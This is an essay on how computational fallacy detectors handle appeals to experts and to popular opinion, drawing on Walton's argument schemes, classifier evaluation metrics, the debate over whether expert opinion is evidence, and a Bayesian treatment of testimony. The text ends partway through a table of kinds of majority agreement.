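# Separating legitimate appeals to authority from manipulation in automated argument classification

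## Appeals to experts and majorities, and the software that labels them

An appeal to authority supports a claim by citing a person or body said to know about the subject. People rely on such arguments constantly, because hardly anyone can personally check most of what they believe about medicine, history or the climate. Some of these appeals are unsound, and since at least 2017, researchers in computational linguistics have built datasets and programs meant to identify the unsound ones, usually as part of a wider effort to detect fallacies in news comments, forum posts and political debates.

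Suppose a reader of a local news site writes, "The heatwaves here are going to get worse. A climatologist said so on the radio this morning." Another reader writes the same comment but with "talk-show host" in place of "climatologist". The pair follows an example in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026). The conclusion they share may well be true. A program that takes only the text as input can separate the comments only by the words that give the speaker's job.

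In this pair of comments, the job title is enough. A name alone, as in "Anna Keller said so", is not enough unless Keller is famous enough to appear in the program's training data. The title is also not enough if the climatologist was talking about vaccines, which are outside a climatologist's field. Neither comment shows whether the climatologist really said it. Appeals to majorities raise similar problems. Agreement among neighbours, as in "Everyone around here knows it", is poor evidence about the climate in 2050, while broad agreement among climatologists is rather good evidence.

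The question is how far software can distinguish deference that a source has earned from influence by trickery or pressure when both are expressed in nearly the same words. The software may flag sound testimony, such as a climatologist's, and give it no weight. It may also accept social pressure as evidence, treating "everyone has already switched" as if everyone had looked into the matter. An AI system that relies on such software for its own judgements will make the same mistakes.

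### Arguments that hold until someone objects

*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark merged from earlier fallacy datasets, defines an argument as one assertion, the conclusion, together with one or more others, the premises, that are meant to establish it. Either part can go unstated. In the first comment, the conclusion is that the heatwaves will get worse, and the stated premise is that a climatologist said so. The argument depends mostly on an unstated premise, roughly that climatologists are usually right about heat. The second comment needs a matching premise about talk-show hosts, which few people would defend if someone stated it.

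Even the climatologist comment does not guarantee its conclusion, since climatologists make mistakes. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that it gives real support which can lapse when new information arrives. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, starts with the example of perception. People judge that a wall is grey from the way it looks, and they are usually right to, though looks can mislead. Pollock calls "thoroughly discredited" the long philosophical tradition that good reasoning must be deductively valid, so that true premises rule out a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists testimony, along with perception and memory, as a source of good but defeasible evidence, and the encyclopedia's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) includes inference from expert opinion among its opening examples.

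Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, meaning information that removes the support for a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as thirty years of local records in which summers get cooler. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, such as learning that the station misquoted the climatologist or that the climatologist was reading out an advertisement. The usual faults in an appeal to authority are undercutting defeaters. For example, learning that the speaker hosts a talk show removes a reason to believe the claim about heatwaves without providing any evidence about heatwaves. Checking whether the conclusion is true therefore doesn't settle whether the argument was good.

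The facts that would defeat an argument also tend to lie outside the comment. Logicians call defeasible reasoning non-monotonic because adding a premise can undo a conclusion, which never happens in deduction. A program that judges comments in isolation may therefore be given the same words from two settings when they make a good argument in only one.

Douglas Walton, who has written more about fallacies than anyone else according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, treated many everyday arguments as instances of argument schemes. These are reusable patterns such as "an expert says so, therefore it is probably true" or "nearly everyone accepts it, therefore it is probably true". Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing the argument. For the expert scheme, one question is whether the person really is an expert in the subject. Good answers create a presumption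 in favour of the conclusion, a question without a clear answer leaves the argument weak, and a plain "no" cancels the presumption. The scheme itself is neutral because people can use it fairly or unfairly.

Philosophers disagree about how to define a fallacy, but the encyclopedia's working definition is adequate here, that a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it really is. A formal fallacy has a faulty logical form. For example, "If it rained, the street is wet; it did not rain; so the street is not wet" fails whatever one substitutes for rain. To identify an informal fallacy, one has to examine the argument's content. Two traditional informal fallacies are relevant here. *Ad verecundiam* is a faulty appeal to authority, in which the person cited is not an authority, is an authority in a different field, or represents only one side when the real authorities disagree. *Ad populum*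 appeals to popular opinion instead of an authority.

Helwe and colleagues use a much stricter definition, on which a fallacy is any argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this makes both the climatologist comment and the talk-show comment fallacies, along with nearly all other testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the same objection to the older textbook definition, which counted good arguments as fallacies even though nobody had offered them as deductions. The effect on *MAFALDA*'s labels may be limited, since its taxonomy also defines each type of fallacy separately, and those narrower definitions probably matter more to the labels. Touché (2026), which organises a series of research competitions on argumentation, gives participants a looser definition, on which a fallacy looks convincing at first glance but is flawed, perhaps because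 the inference is too broad or too weak. This suits defeasible reasoning better, but each annotator has to decide how weak an inference must be to count as a fallacy.

### From labelled examples to a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed list of labels to a piece of text. Building one usually starts with people labeling examples by hand. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) is a competition that draws on Reddit comments. In one sample entry, the writer has given up on Hondas because a friend's Civic died at 80,000 miles and the writer's own CR-V lost its transmission twice. The entry breaks the post into a claim (Honda is unreliable and overrated) and its supports. It also records that the post contains a fallacy and gives the type as hasty generalization. The competition has eight fallacy types, including "authority" and "population", which covers appeals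 to popular opinion.

The first common method is to fine-tune an encoder, a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers. BERT is the best-known example. The encoder is first pretrained on a very large body of ordinary text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, describe how the model learns to predict a word hidden in the middle of a passage from the words on both sides. For fine-tuning, researchers add a small final layer that converts the numbers into one score per label. They run labelled comments through the network and, after each batch, adjust its weights to raise the correct label's score. Singh and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder, in this way with nine labels: eight fallacy types and "none". They kept the version of the network that was most accurate on comments held back from training.

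That procedure doesn't check whether anyone is an expert. The network learns whichever patterns in the wording correlate with the label. If most of the false authorities in the training data are actors and athletes, it can identify them from words about acting and sport, but those words won't help it recognize a retired physicist as a false authority on diet.

The other method needs no training examples of the task. A researcher gives a large language model the comment, a list of labels and an instruction to choose one. The prompt is called zero-shot if it contains no worked examples. *Follow My Lead* (2025) uses a prompt that takes the model through the levels of a hierarchy. The second level lists four kinds of formal fallacy and five kinds of informal fallacy, each with a short definition, and the model must return only the name. The model can draw on what it learned in pretraining, possibly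 including who Anna Keller is, so it depends less on the quirks of one dataset. But its answers depend on how the researcher words the prompt. Singh and colleagues fixed their wording before they sent the first comment, which at least stops anyone from tuning it towards a preferred result.

### Detecting a fallacy and naming it

The second-level list in *Follow My Lead* has no category for non-fallacious arguments. At that stage, the only task is to name the fallacy. A detector often has to determine whether there is a fallacy as well as name it.

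Most of the field recognises, in principle, the difference between detecting a fallacy and naming its type. Touché runs these as separate sub-tasks, and participants in the naming task know in advance that every argument is fallacious. Helwe and colleagues put the yes-or-no decision at level 0 of their taxonomy and the specific types at level 2. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used US presidential debates, with 18,925 items for detection and 3,388 for classification. The classification set is presumably smaller because only fallacious passages need a type.

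Naming a fallacy and deciding whether there is one require different abilities. If the talk-show comment is known to contain a fallacy, a program can name it just by detecting that somebody cites a person as a source. This is scheme recognition, and the climatologist comment would pass the same test. To decide whether a comment contains a fallacy, the program has to assess whether the source deserves trust, which is what the critical questions are for. A nine-label classifier like the one Singh and colleagues trained does both jobs with a single output, so a good overall score can come from either ability.

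### Measuring a detector

The usual measures are all calculated from one table of counts. The table below uses invented figures for a detector that labelled 200 comments, with the annotators' labels in the rows and the detector's in the columns.

| Annotators' label | Detector: false authority | Detector: popularity | Detector: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 30 | 3 | 7 | 40 |
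| Popularity | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| None | 16 | 5 | 119 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 16 | 134 | 200 |

Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct. The detector applied "false authority" 50 times and was right 30 times, a precision of 0.60. Recall is the share of the true cases that the detector found, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and stays low if either is low. It is 0.67 for false authority, 0.44 for popularity and 0.87 for "none".

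Macro-F1, the plain average of those three scores, is 0.66. It gives each label equal weight, however rare, which is its advantage over accuracy, the share of all comments labelled correctly (157 of 200, or 78.5 per cent). A program that labelled every comment "none" would reach 70 per cent accuracy here but a macro-F1 of only 0.27.

The false positive rate is the share of non-fallacious comments that the detector flags as fallacious under any name: 21 of 140, or 15 per cent. This is the measure that bears on the climatologist. It requires a supply of non-fallacious comments, and as Singh and colleagues point out, some datasets have none, so nobody can use them to measure over-flagging. The rate also depends on what sort of comments make up the 140. Suppose that 14 of them are sound appeals to experts and that the detector flags every single one. If it flags only seven of the other 126, the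 overall rate is still 15 per cent. (Papers in this field often call the non-fallacious class "valid", by which they mean only that annotators found no listed fallacy, whatever a logician would say about the deduction.)

The same table separates detecting a fallacy from naming it. The detector flagged 45 of the 60 fallacious comments, a recall of 0.75, and named the fallacy correctly in 38 of those 45. The 15 it missed are false negatives, bad appeals that it treated as legitimate.

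All of this assumes that the annotators' labels are correct, but annotators disagree. The standard check is to have two people label the same items and compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If the detector in the table were a second annotator, the two people would agree on 78.5 per cent of the comments. Random labelling in the proportions shown in the totals would produce 52.7 per cent agreement. Kappa would therefore be 0.258 / 0.473, or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In a real case, two annotators working for Singh and colleagues sorted 183 items into three categories and agreed on 86.3 per cent, with a kappa of 0.74.

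Annotators often disagree about fallacy labels. Helwe and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.515, which they consider moderate agreement, for a set of Reddit comments in which annotators looked for one fallacy at a time. An earlier project that looked only for *ad hominem*, or personal attacks, reached 0.79. Carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. One annotator may read "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" as a sensible warning, while another who knows that contaminated surfaces do not spread the virus reads it as an appeal to fear. Helwe and colleagues therefore accept several labels for the same passage, including "no fallacy" when annotators differ on whether it contains one. Appeals to authority seem especially prone to such disagreement, because the right label can depend on whether the annotator has heard of the person cited.

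## The argument from expert opinion and its critical questions

An annotator who has never heard of the person cited can still work out what would have to be true for the citation to count for anything. Walton's scheme for the argument from expert opinion sets out those conditions. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives several versions of it. The earliest, from 1989, has three premises and a cautious conclusion:

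- E is an expert in domain D.
- E asserts that A is true.
- A belongs to D.
- So A is plausibly true.

A version from 2008 combines the third premise with the first. Another version adds a premise that the others leave unstated, namely that if an expert in the right field asserts something, it is true. Walton reads this premise as a defeasible rule and holds that it is a mistake to treat an expert's word as beyond doubt.

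Each premise can be false independently of the others. The first is false for the talk-show host, the second for a misquoted climatologist, and the third for a climatologist talking about vaccines. An argument can also be poor even when all three premises are true, for instance if an air-conditioning firm paid for the interview or if the climatologist's colleagues all think the forecast absurd. The six critical questions cover both false premises and these other problems. The table below applies them to a fuller version of the heatwave comment: "The heatwaves here are going to get worse. Anna Keller, a climatologist at the university, said so on the radio this morning. She has been measuring them for twenty years."

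| Critical question | What it comes to here | Can a reader answer it from the comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert? | Is Keller a good climatologist? | Partly. The commenter gives a post and a length of service |
| Field: does the claim belong to the source's field? | Do regional heatwaves belong to climatology? | Yes, with a little general knowledge |
| Opinion: what did the source assert, and does it imply the claim? | Did Keller forecast worse heatwaves, or only call them possible? | No. The reader needs the recording |
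| Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable? | Is Keller honest, and does she gain from this forecast? | No |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | What do other climatologists expect for the region? | No |
| Backup evidence: does the source have evidence for the claim? | What do the measurements show, and do they support a forecast? | Partly. The commenter mentions measurements but gives no results |

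Only the field question has a full answer in the text, and the partial answers depend on the commenter's honesty, since anybody can type "a climatologist at the university". Some of the outside knowledge needed is widely available. A well-read person (or a language model) may already know what climatologists generally expect, because it is discussed publicly, but perhaps only a few dozen people could say whether Keller is honest. The original comment doesn't name its climatologist, so nobody can even begin to check whether that person is trustworthy. Walton counts the unnamed expert among the most common faults in everyday appeals to expertise.

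The six questions are not a complete list. Walton developed them by collecting examples of bad arguments and teaching students to deal with them. Each question has subquestions, such as whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious.

### Where the fallacy lies

*Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy* (Walton and Koszowy, 2014) starts from a passage in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the source of the fallacy's Latin name. *Verecundia* means modesty. Locke describes men who have gained a reputation through learning, eminence, power or something else. Questioning such a man looks immodest, and anyone who cites him expects the citation to settle the matter and regards a doubter as insolent. Locke objects to the use of shame, and his objection would apply even if the man cited were right.

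Later textbooks mostly narrowed the subject to faulty appeals to experts. Charles Hamblin quoted Locke's passage in *Fallacies* (1970), the book that revived academic interest in the field. Walton's *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) combined the two traditions, keeping the textbooks' focus on experts but returning to something like Locke's diagnosis. In Walton's account, citing an expert is a reasonable form of argument. It becomes fallacious when the arguer uses the expert's standing to keep the critical questions from being raised, or moves directly from "she is an expert" to "it is true" as if there were no questions to raise. Walton thought that the danger had grown with specialisation, until challenging scientific opinion was as hard as questioning religious authority had once been.

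On Walton's account, a detector would therefore have to look for attempts to shut down critical questions. Suppose someone asks the commenter what Keller's measurements show. The reply "I don't know, but the interview is on the station's website" leaves the question open and tells the other person where to look. The reply "She has a doctorate and you sell carpets, so who are you to ask?" tries to shut it down. The expert, the claim and the evidence are the same in both replies, but only the second commits the fallacy. This makes detection somewhat easier for software, since an attempt to silence a question is often visible in the words, while Keller's competence is not. But such attempts tend to appear in the second or third turn of a conversation, which a dataset of single comments leaves out.

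### Who has to answer

In the usual statement of the theory, asking any one of the six critical questions is enough to suspend the argument. Even someone who accepts all the premises need not accept the conclusion until the proponent, the person who cited the expert, answers adequately. The burden then passes back to the challenger, who must ask another question or accept the conclusion. Because asking a question takes no effort, this rule, taken literally, would let a determined sceptic hold off any expert for ever by asking "But can we really trust her?"

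Walton recalls that the difficulty came to a head in 2001, when the computer scientist Chris Reed asked whether critical questions could appear as statements on an argument diagram. Walton could not see how, because some questions defeat an argument merely by being asked and others have no force until the challenger backs them with evidence. The answer that Walton and Thomas Gordon eventually built into Carneades, a program for modelling arguments, was to settle the matter question by question. Carneades sorts the conditions into three groups:

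- Ordinary premises: the source is an expert, the claim is in the field, and the source did assert it. The audience has to accept these before the argument can start.
- An assumption: the source has evidence. This holds until somebody questions it, and then the proponent must produce some evidence or lose the argument.
- Exceptions: the source is personally unreliable, or other experts say otherwise. These do nothing until the challenger supports them.

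If a reader asks what Keller's measurements show, the commenter has to answer. But the commenter can respond to a question about Keller's honesty with "of course" and wait for the reader to give evidence against it. Proof that Keller lied in an earlier interview would be an undercutting defeater, and the commenter would then have to say more. This difference seems sensible, because people expect an expert to have grounds for an opinion, so it is fair to ask for them, whereas it is easy to question anybody's honesty.

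Walton's real case is a marble statue of a youth, supposedly Greek and from about 530 BC, that the J. Paul Getty Museum bought in 1985 for $7 million. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of its surface, concluded that this could only have happened over many centuries, and ruled out a forger. Then Miriam Kastner, a marine chemist, produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. Her result removed the evidence for Margolis's opinion, so nobody had to attack his competence or honesty. A letter in the statue's papers, dated 1952, also had a postcode that did not exist until 1972.

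Whether the case for the statue succeeds depends partly on the standard of proof. Walton thinks the arguments in favour could succeed if they only had to outweigh those against, but could fail under the stricter standard that buyers of antiquities need because there are so many clever forgers. Annotators who label online comments rarely have such a standard, and the commenter is no longer there to reply. Under the rules of Carneades, the argument in the Keller comment holds for any reader who accepts its three ordinary premises. An annotator who calls the comment fallacious because it contains no data has asked the backup evidence question and treated the lack of a reply as a failure to answer.

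### Experts and officials

Some authorities do not need evidence. Walton and Koszowy distinguish the authority of experts, which comes from knowledge, from administrative authority, which comes from holding an office and includes the power to command. The same person may have both. A doctor who tells a patient which drug suits her condition speaks as an expert. If the doctor revokes an elderly patient's driving licence on medical grounds, the decision is binding because a licensed physician made it. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, the pronouncement creates the marriage rather than reporting it, provided neither person already has a spouse.

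Walton and Koszowy give administrative authority its own scheme:

- D has administrative authority in an institution.
- D tells me to do a certain thing.
- So I should do it.

The conclusion is an action, so the critical questions differ. They are whether I am subject to this institution, whether the instruction applies to my circumstances, whether I have understood it correctly, and whether D really holds the office. None of them concerns evidence or what other authorities think.

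Walton and Koszowy's hypothesis, developed from one in Walton's 1997 book, is that appeals to authority often mislead because people confuse an expert's authority with the authority to give orders. An order leaves less room for questions than an opinion does, so somebody who hears an expert's opinion as an order will feel they have no right to question it, and a proponent can encourage this mistake. The opposite confusion also occurs, as when a commander with no knowledge of a subject expects subordinates to believe a factual claim about it because of the commander's rank. Walton and Koszowy concede that this doesn't fully explain the fallacy, and suggest that simple over-deference may lie behind both sorts of mistake.

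Appeals to official authority and appeals to expertise look alike, which makes them hard to label. "The health ministry says masks are compulsory on trains" reports a rule, and the ministry is the best possible source for it. "The health ministry says masks stop infection" makes a factual claim, so all six critical questions about expert opinion apply. An annotator who treats every official source as an expert will ask for unnecessary medical evidence for the first sentence.

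### How a layperson could find the answers

The scheme provides questions to ask but little guidance on how someone outside the field could answer them. Kutrovátz (2010) makes this objection in *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments*. A person who could answer the six questions would hardly need the expert, because answering them requires knowing how disciplines divide up their subject matter, what various posts and qualifications are worth, what other specialists have asserted and what counts as evidence in the field.

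Kutrovátz reviews several attempts to get around the problem. The philosopher John Hardwig was pessimistic because a layperson who wants to check an expert can only ask another expert, which lengthens the chain of dependence without ending it. He allowed, though, that outsiders can sometimes spot a lie or a financial interest. Scott Brewer, writing about juries, put most trust in credentials but admitted that rival witnesses often have equally good ones. Alvin Goldman preferred track records, because even a very technical field produces some results that outsiders can check. In Keller's case, this would mean comparing her forecasts from ten years ago with the summers that followed. Someone could do this in an afternoon if the forecasts are public, but not from the comment alone.

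Kutrovátz read about 600 comments on four Hungarian blogs from the autumn of 2009, when readers were deciding whether to take the new H1N1 influenza vaccine, and found 110 cases in which a commenter gave a recognisable reason for believing or doubting a claim. The largest group, 39, were general social judgements, such as a feeling that all the hype was suspicious. Another 26 concerned somebody's interests, usually the manufacturer's. In 17 cases the commenter simply deferred, once to an aunt who was a virologist, and in 15 the commenter tried to judge the technical argument directly. Only nine concerned an expert's formal standing or lack of it. Hardly anyone seems to have worked through anything like Walton's list, though Kutrovátz calls the study rough, and it covers only four blogs in one country during one health scare.

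People evaluate arguments from authority better when someone asks them for reasons. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017), in *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, interviewed 24 Dutch university students, none with training in argumentation, about such arguments. The students imagined applying to be a minister's speechwriter. They wrote one strong and one weak argument for a claim, then ranked a set of ready-made arguments, one of which cited three famous footballers in favour of nuclear energy, and explained their ranking.

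All 24 students used the source's expertise as a criterion, and 22 used trustworthiness. One student objected that the footballers were not specialists, and another trusted a professor of nuclear physics who had nothing to gain. Sixteen considered how carefully the source had worded the claim, and some found a hedged opinion more believable than an unhedged one. Thirteen considered how recent the opinion was, after reading a remark about nuclear power that Robert Oppenheimer made in the early 1950s. Only two considered whether other sources agreed, perhaps because the students could not look that up during the interview. Schellens and colleagues did not count backup evidence separately because they merged the ability to provide evidence with expertise.

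So untrained people can apply at least two of Walton's questions without having heard of them, and they also consider date and caution, which are not on his list. Readers can often see both in the text, and a detector could learn to use them too. However, a dishonest writer can add a hedge such as "may" as easily as a credential such as "climatologist".

### Whether an expert's word is evidence at all

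Everything so far assumes that a real expert, speaking honestly and within the field, gives listeners a reason to believe the claim. Mizrahi (2013), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, denies it. The argument has two premises:

1. An expert's word is strong support for a claim only if it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true.
2. According to research on expertise, it does not.

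Mizrahi concludes that arguments from expert opinion are weak, by which he means fallacious, a much more serious fault than being defeasible. He supports the first premise by comparing a method of reasoning to a watch. Nobody would rely on a watch that showed the right time 55 per cent of the time, and a method of reasoning should meet the same standard.

The evidence for the second premise comes from studies of experts at work. Philip Tetlock collected predictions over many years from academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, and found them only slightly more accurate than chance. David Freedman reports in a survey that about two-thirds of findings in leading medical journals are rejected within a few years, and that a doctor's diagnosis has a one in twelve chance of being wrong enough to do significant harm. At Cook County Hospital in Chicago, emergency staff correctly identified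 75 per cent of the patients who were having heart attacks when they relied on their own judgement, and 95 per cent when they used a step-by-step procedure. Mizrahi adds the case of Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two electrochemists whose 1989 announcement that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature was false.

These findings support different conclusions. Tetlock's result fits the second premise well. The hospital figures show that a procedure beats a doctor's judgement, but being right about three heart attacks in four is still much better than guessing. An error rate of one in twelve is alarming in a clinic, but a diagnosis with that error rate would still be good evidence.

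Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, offers five replies to Mizrahi. Two question whether the studies represent expert opinion in general. One is that experts spend much of their time reporting what their field has already established, as a physics professor does in a lecture, and forecasts are riskier than reports. The other is that nearly all of Mizrahi's evidence comes from politics, economics, medicine and psychology, where many influences act at once, so bad forecasting in those fields is weak evidence about chemists.

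The third reply is that people may mistake a non-expert for an expert. Mizrahi had cited an FBI estimate that counterfeiting costs American businesses $200 to $250 billion a year, but the FBI had no record of the estimate's source or method. Seidel takes this to show that the FBI is not an expert on business losses, however good it is at catching counterfeiters. But Seidel also recognizes that if every failure proved that the person was not a real expert, no study could count against experts.

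Seidel's fourth reply is that expertise is relative to a time and a group. Aristotle's ignorance of DNA does not disqualify him as a biologist, and when a journal's findings later need revision, its field may be making progress. The fifth reply is that Mizrahi's argument undermines itself. Mizrahi did not conduct Tetlock's study or repeat the fusion experiment, and knows that the experiment failed from other experts, who said they could not reproduce it.

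In *Mizrahi and Seidel*, Hinton (2015) finds that the two often mean different things by "expert" and "opinion", and concludes that Mizrahi is right about predictions but that Seidel is right that this doesn't extend to expert opinion in general. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. Mizrahi has not conceded, and complains in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that the critics have attacked the wording and the examples without justifying the assumption that expert judgement is reliable. Keller's forecast is hard to place between the two positions because it is a prediction, but from a field with a good deal of physics and measurement behind it.

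Walton replied that Mizrahi had reduced the scheme to a single premise, "an expert says so", and left out the questions that make it usable. Mizrahi had anticipated a similar objection with a dilemma. If other experts agree with the claim, or evidence supports it, then the agreement and the evidence are reasons to believe it, and the expert's word is no longer its only support. If they are missing, nobody should believe the claim. In practice, both views would lead a reader to make much the same enquiries. They differ over people who can't make those enquiries, including most radio listeners. Walton's view gives these people a presumption in Keller's favour, while Mizrahi's gives them almost no reason to believe the claim.

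### Putting a number on one source

The dispute is about how much an assertion changes the probability of a claim, and there is a standard way to calculate that. Let the prior be the probability that a listener gives the claim before hearing the source. Let *t* be the probability that the source would assert the claim if it were true, and *f* the probability that the source would assert it if it were false. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability after the assertion:

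new probability = (prior × *t*) / (prior × *t* + (1 − prior) × *f*)

Suppose a listener's prior for worse heatwaves is 0.3. Keller would forecast them with probability 0.9 if they were coming and 0.2 if they were not, so her forecast raises the listener's probability to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66. An air-conditioning salesman would predict worse heatwaves with probability 0.95 if they were coming and 0.9 if they were not. After hearing him, the listener's probability should be 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.63), or about 0.31, barely above her prior. The salesman is slightly more likely than Keller to predict worse heatwaves when they are coming, but his prediction is almost no evidence because he would be nearly as likely to make it if they were not. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *t* to *f*, which is 4.5 for Keller and about 1.06 for the salesman.

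In *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) turned Walton's scheme into a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables with probabilities attached, in which the source's expertise and trustworthiness both affect how much the assertion counts. In two experiments, people rated how convincing they found a claim that an expert had supported, and their ratings broadly followed the model's predictions.

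The calculation resolves part of the disagreement between Mizrahi and Seidel. A source who is right 55 per cent of the time on yes-or-no matters, whichever answer is true, has a *t* of 0.55 and an *f* of 0.45. Such a source raises the listener's probability for a claim from 0.3 to only 0.34, so Mizrahi is right that this is weak evidence. Seidel's point about predictions and settled facts means that the same expert has different values of *t* and *f* for different claims. Mizrahi also conflates two tests, whether the expert's word makes a claim more likely than before and whether it makes the claim more likely true than false. If the prior were 0.02, Keller's forecast, with the same *t* and *f*, would raise the probability to about 0.08. The claim would then be four times as probable as before but still probably false.

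The critical questions are reasons to change *t* and *f*. Suppose that the listener suspects that the air-conditioning firm paid Keller, and that a paid climatologist would behave exactly like the salesman. The table shows how confident this listener should be after hearing Keller's forecast, again starting from 0.3.

| Listener's probability that the firm paid Keller | Probability of worse heatwaves after the forecast |
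|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.31 |

An unanswered question about trust therefore weakens the argument to some degree. Walton makes the same point informally when he writes that an argument grows stronger as its proponent answers more questions, but he concedes that Carneades has no settled method for combining support from several arguments. Bayes' theorem provides a method for a single source, but with several sources we must also establish whether they are independent.

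Kutrovátz's complaint also applies to Bayesian models, because the values of *t* and *f* for a stranger on the radio are no easier to find than the answers to Walton's questions. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument from expert opinion* (2022) takes a step towards finding them by using studies of what makes experts reliable to rebuild the critical questions before putting them into a network. Walton, however, resists reading the scheme as a statistical rule.

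A detector that labels appeals only as "fallacious" or "not fallacious" needs a threshold on this scale. If the threshold is 0.5, a listener with a suspicion of 0.2 calls the appeal sound and one with a suspicion of 0.5 calls it fallacious, though they differ only in how far they trust a stranger. The listener with a suspicion of 0.5 gives the same label as one who is certain that the firm paid, even though the forecast raised the former's belief from 0.3 to 0.42 and barely changed the latter's.

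## Expert consensus, popular opinion and bandwagon pressure

Many comments that appeal to authority cite how many people hold a view, rather than an individual expert like Anna Keller, as a reason to agree. A commenter might write "Nearly all climatologists expect the heatwaves here to get worse" or "Nearly everyone in town expects the heatwaves here to get worse". A headcount is harder to assess than one expert's word, because how much a hundred people's agreement adds to one person's opinion depends on how they came to agree.

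### The scheme for popular opinion

Walton's scheme for the argument from popular opinion is very short. Herman and Oswald (2021), in *Everybody Knows that There Is Something Odd About Ad Populum Arguments*, find wide agreement on its structure:

- Everybody in a particular reference group G accepts A.
- So A is true, or you should accept A.

"Everybody" usually means a large majority. Walton and Macagno (2005), in *Common Knowledge in Argumentation*, call the bare version, which names no group, very weak. They allow it some weight when people know little and have to decide whether to accept a claim for the time being, so that they can act or get on with a discussion. They list three critical questions for a version that does name its group:

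- Does a large majority of the group accept A?
- Is there other evidence that A is false?
- What reason is there to think that this majority is likely to be right?

When a speaker claims that most people hold a view, the claim is quite often false. Herman and Oswald collected 28 examples of "everybody knows" from websites, Twitter and online newspapers, and argue that in public discourse the phrase seldom refers to everybody. One writer declared that everybody knows autumn is the best season just after calling people who miss the summer "suckers", so she knew that some people disagreed. Donald Trump told reporters in Helsinki that everybody knew there had been no collusion with Russia, while investigators were still trying to find out whether there had been. Speakers can also use the phrase to avoid giving evidence, because it presents a claim as common knowledge that needs no proof.

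van Laar (2023), in *Arguments from Popularity*, discusses a similar case from the Dutch parliament. In 2015 the politician Geert Wilders said that "the whole of the Netherlands" saw a catastrophe coming in the arrival of Syrian asylum seekers. Others in the debate replied that most citizens had voted for representatives who wanted a much more lenient policy.

The question of whether the majority is likely to be right matters most, and Walton's subtypes differ mainly on this point. Walton identified eleven subtypes in *Appeal to Popular Opinion*, and his later book with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno has nine. Only a few of them matter for distinguishing evidence from pressure.

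One type of argument from popular opinion appeals to a majority in a position to know. Jansen (2020), in *The people want it*, quotes the scheme, which adds the premise that the group "is in a special position to know that A is true". Jansen also retells Walton's example of a traveller looking for the exit of an unfamiliar station, who follows the crowd because these people look like locals and locals probably know the way. If they are a tour group that has just got off the same train, the traveller no longer has that reason to follow them, even though the crowd is just as large.

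The expert subtype adds the premise that G is a group of experts in the relevant domain. "Nearly all climatologists expect worse heatwaves" therefore fits both the popular opinion and expert opinion schemes, and the critical questions for each apply.

Appeals to common practice cite what people do instead of what they believe. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates critical questions for political debates. For these appeals, the paper lists questions about whether the practice is really widespread, whether its popularity indicates that it is correct or valuable, and whether it might be flawed anyway. If all the neighbours water their gardens at noon, that is weak evidence that noon is a good time, but if they all drive on the right, that is an excellent reason to do the same, because a convention is correct only as long as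 people follow it. Van Laar makes a similar point about language. If nearly everyone in the Netherlands wanted to replace Dutch with Frisian, and nobody abroad objected, the change could be good because it was popular.

Snob appeal and common-folk appeal are meant to make the hearer want to belong to a group. A snob appeal might be "Discerning people stopped doubting this years ago." The website Logically Fallacious illustrates the common-folk version with a politician who owns several private jets, claims to put on trousers one leg at a time like everybody else, and asks to be believed about a tax increase for that reason. Neither appeal gives a reason to think the group is right. Van Laar is inclined not to count them as arguments, because they appeal to the hearer's feelings without offering any reasoning to inspect.

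Some philosophers think that the better subtypes do not make the basic argument from popularity legitimate. According to Jansen, David Godden objects that Walton has shown only that the argument can succeed with an added premise, which leaves the basic form still fallacious. Van Laar keeps the reference group inside the argument and treats the case for trusting that group as a second, supporting argument. On either account, the number of people who hold a view is not enough, and someone judging a comment has to look for a reason to trust those people.

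### Four uses of a headcount

"Most people agree" can refer to three different kinds of agreement, and a speaker can also use the phrase to pressure someone to conform.

| | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Nearly all the people qualified to judge a question accept the same answer because of the evidence in their field | "Nearly all climatologists who study this region expect worse heatwaves." |
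| Informed majority | Most members of a group accept a claim about something they have been able to observe, though they are not specialists | "Most growers in the valley say their grapes ripen earlier than twenty years ago." |
| Mere popularity | Most members of a group accept a claim, and nothing suggests that they are better placed to judge it than anyone else | "Most people in town expect worse heatwaves." |
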